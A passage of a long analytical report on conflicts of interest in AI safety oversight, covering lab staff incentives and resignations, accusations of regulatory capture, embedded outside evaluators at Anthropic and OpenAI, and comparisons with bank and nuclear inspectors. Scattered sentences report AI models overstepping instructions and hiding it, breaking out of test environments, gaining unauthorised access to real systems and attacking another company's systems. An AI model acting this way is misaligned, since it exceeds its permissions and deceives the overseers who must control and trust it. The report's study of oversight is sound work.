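The delay was also a fairly easy test of whether safety can override profit, because releasing the model might have harmed OpenAI commercially. Businesses don't want to hand their work to an agent that oversteps its instructions and hides it. The delay was short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A harder test would be a popular, very profitable model that endangered only people who weren't paying for it.

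A cancelled launch is also much more visible than an overruled objection. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet its launch date. No AI company publishes a full list of its safety staff's recommendations to delay or change a model and what it did about each one, so outsiders can't judge how often the staff succeed.

### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

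Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years in the industry. He built AI systems rather than checking them, working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from enormous amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

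Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure on it, but not fake. Coxon said researchers saw the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make these decisions alone.

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that a former Anthropic employee left after four months, two months before he would have earned his first shares. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. Forfeiting the shares is good evidence that he meant what he said, but much weaker evidence that he was right. He still owned shares in OpenAI and might have gained by damaging its main rival, but he criticised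 OpenAI too, saying its staff understood the stakes less well than Anthropic's did.

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two senior safety researchers still at Anthropic publicly supported parts of the resigning researcher's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent systems safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

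This warning was written while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so the prospect of a windfall evidently doesn't stop everyone from speaking out. A company would hardly advertise that it has no plan for controlling what it is building, which counts against the sceptics who treat such warnings as advertising for a powerful product.

But neither man resigned. In the earlier illustration, someone who stood to gain $5 million would accept up to a 28% risk of death, so a purely selfish employee who put the risk at 10% might stay. An entirely unselfish employee might also stay, believing that rivals would create nearly the same risk anyway. Outsiders therefore can't tell these motives apart from who stays.

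In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development. Nolan reports that they included senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and a slowdown that applied to every company would not make any of them fall behind the others. Still, people who cared only about the value of their shares would be unlikely to ask for a slowdown.

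According to Nolan, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training, partly in response to these staff concerns, while they investigated incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions during tests. But on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. The concerns seem to have affected how the companies proceeded more than whether they went ahead.

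### Zarkesh on motivated reasoning

Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic at about the same time as Coxon, after almost two years in which he rose to lead a research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes a bias that has little to do with money. Employees believe Anthropic is more responsible than its rivals, so they see keeping it ahead as helping the world. A precaution that might make the company lose its lead then looks harmful, even to people who care a great deal about safety.

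Zarkesh thinks this belief is also hard to give up. If OpenAI's leaders turned out to be nearly as well-intentioned as Anthropic's, racing them would be harder to justify, and people who had built their identity around doing good would have to consider that their work had made things worse. Employees therefore have a reason to keep thinking badly of competitors. Zarkesh says he did not realize the full extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left.

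His main evidence is the change in Anthropic's strategy. The company was at first unsure whether to work on making AI more capable at all, and later aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Eventually, he says, it came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. It also dropped a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions. These changes fit his explanation, but Anthropic could also have honestly changed its mind as rivals caught up and pausing alone came to seem pointless.

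Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with some sacrifices, such as delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. His account may be biased in the other direction. People who leave a well-paid job on principle have a reason to believe the principle was sound, and he spent the following months talking to people outside the company, some of whom presumably agreed with him.

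If he is right, paying safety researchers in cash instead of shares would remove only part of the problem. An employee who gave away every share could still believe that the world needed Anthropic to win. Conflict-of-interest policies focus on money, so they would not cover this bias.

### The accusation that the field serves the companies

Zarkesh expects every company's views on regulation to reflect its competitive interests to some degree. Other critics go further and argue that AI safety as a whole helps the industry control its own regulation. In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies might capture American policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials discuss, and ten mentioned influence over academics. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argued in 2025 that companies use safety practices such as evaluations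 to steer governments towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. Metcalf argued the same year that safety regulation could also serve private interests. A costly licence that kept out smaller competitors would be an example, much like the trucking rules that Stigler described.

These works explain how capture could happen, but they don't establish that it has. Like Olney's letter about the railroads, the interviews record opinions.

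A more specific complaint concerns a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. The bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would have overridden some state laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the bill stronger in some ways than the main bill before Congress and weaker in others. He thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have displaced. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that it would rewrite that part.

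In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin had already accused Anthropic of lobbying against regulation while using talk of safety to recruit people who worry about AI. He urged its employees to stop deferring to chief executive Dario Amodei on politics.

The draft bill, like OpenAI's white paper in Europe, was lobbying, which alone is not capture. Many of the bill's harshest critics were safety advocates, which also counts against the claim that the whole field serves the companies. But most of these critics don't work for Anthropic, so their criticism isn't evidence of how free its employees feel to speak out. Slightly better evidence comes from 2024, when more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies publicly supported SB 1047, a California safety bill that OpenAI opposed.

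Some of the academic critics have ties to the field. Wei was affiliated with RAND, a research institute that has received large grants from Open Philanthropy, and Judge has worked at a safety research centre in Berkeley that Open Philanthropy helped to launch. These ties might have given them reasons to avoid criticising the field, which makes their criticism a little more credible.

### The accusation that it profits from alarm

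The opposite accusation is that AI safety researchers exaggerate the danger to gain money and power. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. The most detailed version, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), describes a cycle in which companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicise alarming incidents, donors subsidise journalists who cover them, and the resulting fear creates demand for more evaluators and regulators.

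This is partly true. Donors who worry about AI fund journalism about it, and investors in AI companies fund groups that assess those companies. A law requiring outside evaluators would create work for the organisations that supply them. Like Niskanen's officials, these groups could get bigger budgets if the danger were greater.

But most of the article's evidence is about connections between people. Its examples include an adviser to an OpenAI programme who had once proposed restrictions on Donald Trump's Facebook account, and the head of an evaluation group who favours open borders. Neither fact bears on whether the group's test results are accurate. Some of the alarming incidents are also beyond dispute, since OpenAI and Anthropic themselves announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

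Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly in its filing for investors and played down the danger quite a lot. If the company used alarm to raise its value, one would expect plenty of it there. This isn't conclusive, because companies' lawyers write such filings cautiously.

Amodei has also been less blunt in public than some of his staff. According to Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, when a television interviewer asked Amodei whether he believed AI could kill all humans, he instead said that Coxon had not mainly been criticising Anthropic. Coxon quickly rejected that description. Soares has a stake in the argument too, because he runs a nonprofit that raises money to warn about superintelligence.

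The people who make this accusation have interests too. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Sacks, a venture capitalist, still held stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI, though he denied any conflict of interest. The Foundation for Freedom Online takes donations through another nonprofit, and American charities generally don't have to publicly name their donors.

Both sides also have wealthy political backers. According to Canelakes, Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are major funders of Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict regulation and launched with more than $100 million.

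### How to measure the bias

Very little of this argument is based on data. In Field's survey, safety researchers were much more worried about catastrophe than industry staff, but people may have chosen their jobs because of views they already held. Finding out whether shares or salaries change people's judgement would require following the same people over time or varying what they stand to gain.

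In spring 2027, when many Anthropic employees will become free to sell their shares, researchers could test whether owning them affects safety staff's judgment. They could ask safety staff beforehand, in confidence, how dangerous they think the company's models are and which precautions they would require, then repeat the questions after some have sold. If those who sold became noticeably stricter than those who kept their shares, that would suggest the shares had been influencing them. It would not be proof, since people who have become worried about the company may be more likely to sell.

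To test whether working for an AI company affects people's judgement of its safety, researchers could write a safety report about an invented model and give it to staff at two companies, randomly labelling each copy with one company's name or the other's. If people consistently demanded fewer precautions when the report carried their own employer's name, something about working there would be affecting their judgement. The experiment wouldn't show whether the cause was money, loyalty or the belief that their company is the responsible one, but comparing people with large and small shareholdings would help to separate these.

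Exaggeration is easier to test, because researchers who warn about AI also make predictions about the near future. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI specialists gave an 8.6% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, but the specialists were closer. This is evidence against the idea that specialists exaggerate progress, although it doesn't show whether they exaggerate the danger.

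## Can outside evaluators be both informed and independent?

Safety researchers inside AI companies know the models best, but many own shares in the company and have careers there. An outsider without those stakes could check their work, but could check little of it using only public information. To find out how a model behaved in training, or what its engineers privately think of it, an outsider needs access that only the company can grant, and the company can usually withdraw that access later.

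This puts pressure even on an evaluator who cares only about the public, and the company wouldn't have to threaten anyone. Suppose an evaluator expects to do six more assessments at a company, each worth as much to the public as the current one, and thinks that publishing a harsh finding carries a 20% chance of losing them all. The expected loss from publishing is then 1.2 assessments, which is more than the current one is worth. The evaluator could reasonably decide to soften the finding. If the relationship has no fixed end, the same reasoning applies next time, and the harsh findings may never come out.

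On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed Anthropic to admitting *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators station inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's AI agents had recently attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the details had alarmed many people in the field.

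### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was the first group to get this access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should hold no Anthropic shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six employees equipment and workspace in its offices. A Japanese news report by 春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), says that they can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. It also works on narrower terms with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm.

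On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire. Apollo has published its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce has published its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further details from OpenAI and the assessors.

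| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents |
| What it can publish | Its risk assessments | Two reports | One report, covering only models OpenAI has released |
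| What the company can redact | Certain sensitive findings | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

Apollo will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run.

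Goodfire, by contrast, studies the inner workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. The work may be very useful to OpenAI, but a firm hired to help improve a model is poorly placed to tell the public whether the model is safe.

Neither METR nor Transluce charges the companies for these assessments, but AI companies give METR free access and tokens, the units in which they sell use of their models. OpenAI will pay for Transluce's computing and provide devices and a workspace.

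The companies have more control over how long the arrangements last. Mowshowitz points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do any of this. Its pilots will end unless it agrees to new ones. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore be finishing a report on OpenAI's tests at about the same time as it is negotiating for better access to them.

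Several researchers told NPR that OpenAI's terms fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI responded that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to talk to employees OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

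The rules on conversations matter because employees often know things that nobody has written down. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Under these terms, Richard Feynman could have printed the shuttle engineers' risk estimates only if NASA had confirmed them or he had established them some other way. Apollo can at least tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, and a refusal would attract attention.

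*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw, since publishing it early would help attackers. A delay is harder to justify for a finding that a model deceives its users, who would want to know before the company has fixed it.

### The evaluators' own standard

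Two months before OpenAI announced its pilots, more than 100 people had signed an open letter on what embedded evaluation should involve, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum is an association of evaluation organisations. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and several people who run such organisations, who would gain work and influence if companies accepted the terms. The letter sets out five conditions:

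- No AI company owns or governs the evaluator or does significant other business with it, and no payment depends on the findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses possible conflicts of interest.
- Companies admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms. Companies can redact only for a limited time, to protect such things as intellectual property, privacy and public safety. Evaluators can also go directly to the company's board.
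- Companies don't retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding they can count on even after reaching one.
- Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

OpenAI's pilots clearly fail the last condition. The ban on publishing Transluce's results about unreleased models is also hard to reconcile with the third, although Transluce will give its full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer on access.

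The condition against retaliation is the hardest to enforce. A company can promise not to sue an evaluator or cut off a project halfway through. But if it hires a more agreeable evaluator next year, outsiders will struggle to prove that this was punishment.

The letter gives AEF-1, a standard of about 19 pages that the forum had already published, as an example of how to turn such conditions into rules. Under AEF-1, the company may not exercise organisational or financial control over its evaluator. The evaluator must publish a policy on conflicts of interest and disclose any that are relevant to the evaluation. A checklist covers particular conflicts, such as whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the company. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun using the standard.

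### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best test so far of what close access can achieve. METR published it on 5 November, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI development, because if each model helps to build a better one, AI could advance faster than the precautions.

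The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, so most of it came before METR's embedded access began. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, and let it interview researchers. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

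Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. Brinsa reports that they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. In METR's main analysis, scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other plausible assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, and its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

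The assessment also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private report put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but most readers would have taken it to mean something well below two. An outsider with only the public version could not have reached METR's conclusion that it "overall understates the level of acceleration" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

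In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

Readers can check very little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

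Anthropic's reason for redacting is serious, since a report on the danger of faster AI development would defeat its own purpose if it helped rivals speed up. But a company that only wanted to protect a commercial lead would give the same reason. Outsiders can't tell which motive explains a particular redaction, so they have to trust METR to object if Anthropic abuses its right to redact.

METR had already criticised Anthropic in May, in a review of the company's February report on the risk that its models could automate research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe this way. Much of its evidence came from a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked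 the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

METR agreed with the original report's conclusion because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and published its original review alongside an updated one so that readers could see what had changed.

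These reviews are good evidence that an evaluator with close ties to a company can embarrass it in public and be invited back. They are weaker evidence that METR would tell the public a model was too dangerous to use, because both times it agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low. Nobody has yet seen METR decide whether to state a conclusion that would cost Anthropic billions, and an evaluator worried about losing access might well hesitate to do so even if it criticised the company's methods freely.

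The terms have also varied widely between projects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR (2026) drafted a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic could then edit, although METR approved the final version.

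Anthropic redacted nothing from the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, where it had a veto, but a great deal from the November assessment. The most likely explanation is that the review drew only on an internal report, while the assessment drew on detailed data about how Anthropic trains its models. Better access gives evaluators stronger evidence for their conclusions, but it can leave the public with a smaller share of that evidence to examine.

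### Who the evaluators depend on

An evaluator's independence matters more when readers can't check the evidence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) answers no and gives four reasons.

One threat to independence is social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that many of METR's staff would have to step aside if held to the standard for accountants, who can't audit people they have dated or lived with. The disclosure supports the general complaint, but it doesn't show how many of the people assessing Anthropic have ties that close.

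The second objection is that METR is small. It has told journalists it has about 35 employees. The six at Anthropic work among about 5,300 staff and can't watch everything the company does, although the November assessment suggests that a small team can answer one well-chosen question.

Gyges also objects that METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens that could be worth millions of dollars. METR confirms on its website that the companies provide tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges adds that Coefficient Giving, whose main donors had invested in Anthropic, funded a RAND programme that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits to having no proof. The sum is also small compared with the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR said in August it had raised in six months. A large budget makes METR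 less dependent on any one donor, but that helps only if the donors don't all have money or friends in the same companies.

The last objection is that METR has no authority, since Anthropic can dismiss it. This is correct, and METR's staff know it. But Gyges overstates the contrast with banking by writing that regulators will send bankers to prison. Bank examiners can refer suspected crimes to prosecutors, but only a court can imprison anyone.

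METR has never claimed to be a regulator. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had neither audited anything nor claimed to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Gyges and METR therefore agree more than the tone of Gyges's criticism suggests. The comparison with bank supervisors came from Amodei, and Gyges mainly blames METR for not publicly rejecting it.

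In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) extends the complaint to the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members. He traces how rich investors in AI companies fund charities that fund evaluators, and how staff move between all three. For example, a METR board member, formerly its chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks whether people would trust a group called "Cleaner Futures" to inspect BP and Shell if it were funded by a charity with similar links to the oil industry.

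Among outside evaluators, Transluce has published the most precise funding figures. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 38% of its 2025 revenue came from employees of Anthropic (32%) and OpenAI (6%). These were all personal donations with no conditions on their use, and none came from the companies themselves. Transluce bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems, and the organisation itself owns no shares in AI companies.

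The split makes the likely direction of any bias less obvious. Transluce is about to assess OpenAI while getting five times as much from the staff of OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic. If donations influence it at all, it could be too harsh on OpenAI rather than too lenient. Assessing Anthropic would be much more awkward, because a damaging report could lower the value of the shares that might fund future donations.

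Bak-Coleman asks whether the public can reasonably regard evaluators with these connections as independent. The connections don't prove that any report was biased, but his argument doesn't depend on that. He applies METR's own test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. Someone who already distrusts the AI industry probably would.

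In the post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) looks for loopholes in AEF-1. The checklist covers whether evaluators currently work for the company or a direct competitor, but not whether they used to or are discussing a job there. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant.

His most striking example comes from the November assessment of Anthropic. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR could truthfully answer "no" to the question about working there. METR disclosed the talks in its own report, which is how Bak-Coleman knew about them. The loophole is real, but it is more in the checklist than in the standard, because AEF-1 also generally requires evaluators to clearly disclose relevant conflicts of interest. An evaluator who hid such talks would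 probably break the standard even though no item on the checklist mentions them. Readers who know about the talks still can't tell how far to adjust METR's estimate, which is the usual weakness of disclosure.

Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 stops OpenAI from controlling an evaluator that assesses it, but doesn't expressly stop a competitor such as Anthropic from controlling that evaluator. In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which is now one of OpenAI's assessors. Bak-Coleman accepts that public announcements don't show whether the investment gives Anthropic any control. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it.

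He also points out that AEF-1 can't stop companies from using future access to influence evaluators. This is probably the most important gap, and no set of rules for evaluators could close it, because an evaluator that refuses fees, sells its shares and names its donors would still need the company's permission to come back.

### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Amodei's comparison with banking is less reassuring than it sounds. American regulators have long kept examiners inside the largest banks, with a legal right to see the banks' records. Yet the Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervised several of the biggest banks before the financial crisis and failed to see how much danger they were in.

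In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former banker, to find out why the Fed's supervisors had missed the risks that led to the financial crisis. Beim interviewed staff in confidence and found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own bosses. They sought consensus before making decisions, which tended to water down criticism. One person said they saw regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim's report stayed confidential until 2011, when a commission on the crisis released it.

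The New York Fed then hired specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who started in late 2011 and examined Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on the recordings in 2014. In one meeting, the Fed's senior official at Goldman described a deal with the Spanish bank Santander as "legal but shady". The examiners asked Goldman a few questions about the deal, and afterwards a colleague worried that they might have been too confrontational.

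Segarra had also concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to change this finding. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, seven months after hiring her, but denied that her findings were the reason. A court threw out her lawsuit without deciding whether she had been right about Goldman. The recordings give only part of one side of the dispute, but their tone matches what Beim had heard from her predecessors.

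Those examiners had legal powers, worked for public employers and didn't need Goldman's permission to be there, yet many still seem to have found it uncomfortable to press the people they worked beside. METR's staff at Anthropic have none of these protections, and some were friends with the company's employees before they arrived.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has more experience trying to prevent this. It has stationed resident inspectors at American power plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two at each site. Its rules entitle them to "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", which is very close to what Amodei and Altman promised. Plant staff are not allowed to warn each other that an inspector has arrived. To keep inspectors from becoming too attached to a plant, the NRC has generally limited their postings to seven years.

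Resident inspectors can miss serious damage too. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid. Only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick was still holding back the high-pressure water inside. Resident inspectors had worked at the plant throughout the years in which the hole grew. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but let it run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general concluded that it did so in large part to spare the owner the cost.

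The inspectors nevertheless have several things that embedded AI evaluators lack:

- The law gives them access, so neither a bank nor a power company can end the arrangement because it dislikes a report.
- Their agencies can fine a company, order changes or shut a plant down.
- No single company can cut off their pay. The NRC recovers most of its budget from the industry, but through compulsory fees, much like the common fund that paid auditors in the Gujarat trial.
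- It is a crime for them to work on a matter that affects a company with which they are negotiating a job. Senior bank examiners must also generally wait a year before joining a bank they examined.
- Rotation limits how long they can spend with the same people.

The difference is clearest in the rule on job talks. METR disclosed such talks in its report as a possible conflict of interest, but a federal inspector who held them and kept working on the case could have been prosecuted.

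AI evaluators could adopt some of these protections without a new law. METR could rotate its staff and bar anyone who assesses Anthropic from taking a job there for a year afterward. OpenAI's protocols already include cooling-off periods. Donors could guarantee an evaluator's budget for several years, whatever it finds. But only a government can give evaluators a right to stay that the company can't revoke.

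METR can publish its findings, which gives it one advantage over bank examiners. Bank examinations are confidential, and disclosing one without permission can be a crime. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, but its depositors knew nothing about them. METR told the public within a week of finishing its work that Anthropic had understated how fast it was moving. The NRC has legal authority and still publishes most of its inspection reports, withholding mainly details about security.

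Bank and reactor inspectors also have written rules to enforce, such as how much capital a bank must hold or how often a plant must test a pump. Cotra argues that AI has nothing comparable. Companies don't make standard safety claims that an outsider could verify, and a model that does well on a test of its behaviour may have learned to pass that test. She wants companies to publish much more of the evidence, so that many researchers can argue over it and standards can develop. Until standards develop, a government inspector at Anthropic could insist on seeing everything but would have few agreed limits to enforce.

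## Which procedures keep dissenters heard?

An evaluator or engineer who finds a danger must still get the warning to someone who can act on it. Morton Thiokol's engineers objected to launching Challenger, but the officials who made the final decision never learned of their objections. Organisations have tried several ways to prevent this, and there is enough evidence to judge some of them.

### Devil's advocates

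A devil's advocate is someone whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. Marchio (2023), in *Analytical Tradecraft*, traces the position to Pope Sixtus V, whose advocate made the case against candidates for sainthood.

Experiments suggest that a devil's advocate is better than no dissent at all. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk, which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who weren't. Valacich and Schwenk, in a paper on group decisions made in person or by computer, report that past research found groups also did better with a devil's advocate than when they simply relied on expert advice. Groups that debated two opposing plans did better too.

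The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether it matters that a devil's advocate is only playing a part. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments. Each participant considered a compensation claim with what seemed to be three other people, two of whom agreed with the participant that the payment should be low. In one version, the third person agreed too. In the other two, the third person argued for a high payment, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The researchers scripted all the arguments and gave both kinds of dissenter the same ones.

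In an early study, people who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further reasons for the view they already held. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates. One was known to agree privately with the assigned position, one was known to disagree, and the third's private view was unknown. The sincere dissenter beat all three on the number and quality of solutions people produced. The comparison with the advocate who was known to agree is the most telling, because only the role was different. Nemeth said in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

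These were short laboratory tasks, and having more ideas does not necessarily lead to a better decision. Sincere disagreement also has drawbacks. In De Dreu and Weingart's analysis, teams with more disagreement about their work tended to perform worse, though this may be partly because failing teams argue more.

Israel has the best-known permanent devil's advocate. Egypt and Syria surprised it with an attack in October 1973, and the following year its military intelligence service set up a department to check and contradict the assessments of other branches, according to Al Majalla. The department has been right on at least two important occasions. One was before the 2006 Lebanon war, when it argued that Hezbollah had Iranian anti-ship missiles and naval intelligence denied it. Because of that denial, an Israeli ship had not switched on its missile defences when one of these missiles hit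 it and killed four people, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security*.

In 2023 the head of the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit warned four times in three weeks that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He wrote to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September and made the same argument at two meetings. Hamas attacked on 7 October. The details of the warnings come from a letter he wrote after the attack, and as he described them, they did not say when or how Hamas would strike. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* (2024) says senior officials ignored both written warnings and that the unit had shrunk to a handful of people.

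A person who is paid to disagree conveys little by disagreeing, because colleagues expect an objection whatever the evidence. But sincere warnings can be ignored too. In July 2023, a junior Israeli signals intelligence analyst, who had not been assigned to disagree, warned that Hamas was rehearsing a plan to invade. Her superiors dismissed the plan as fantasy. An alarm earlier that year had come to nothing, which probably made later warnings easier to ignore.

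### The nuclear regulator's formal channel

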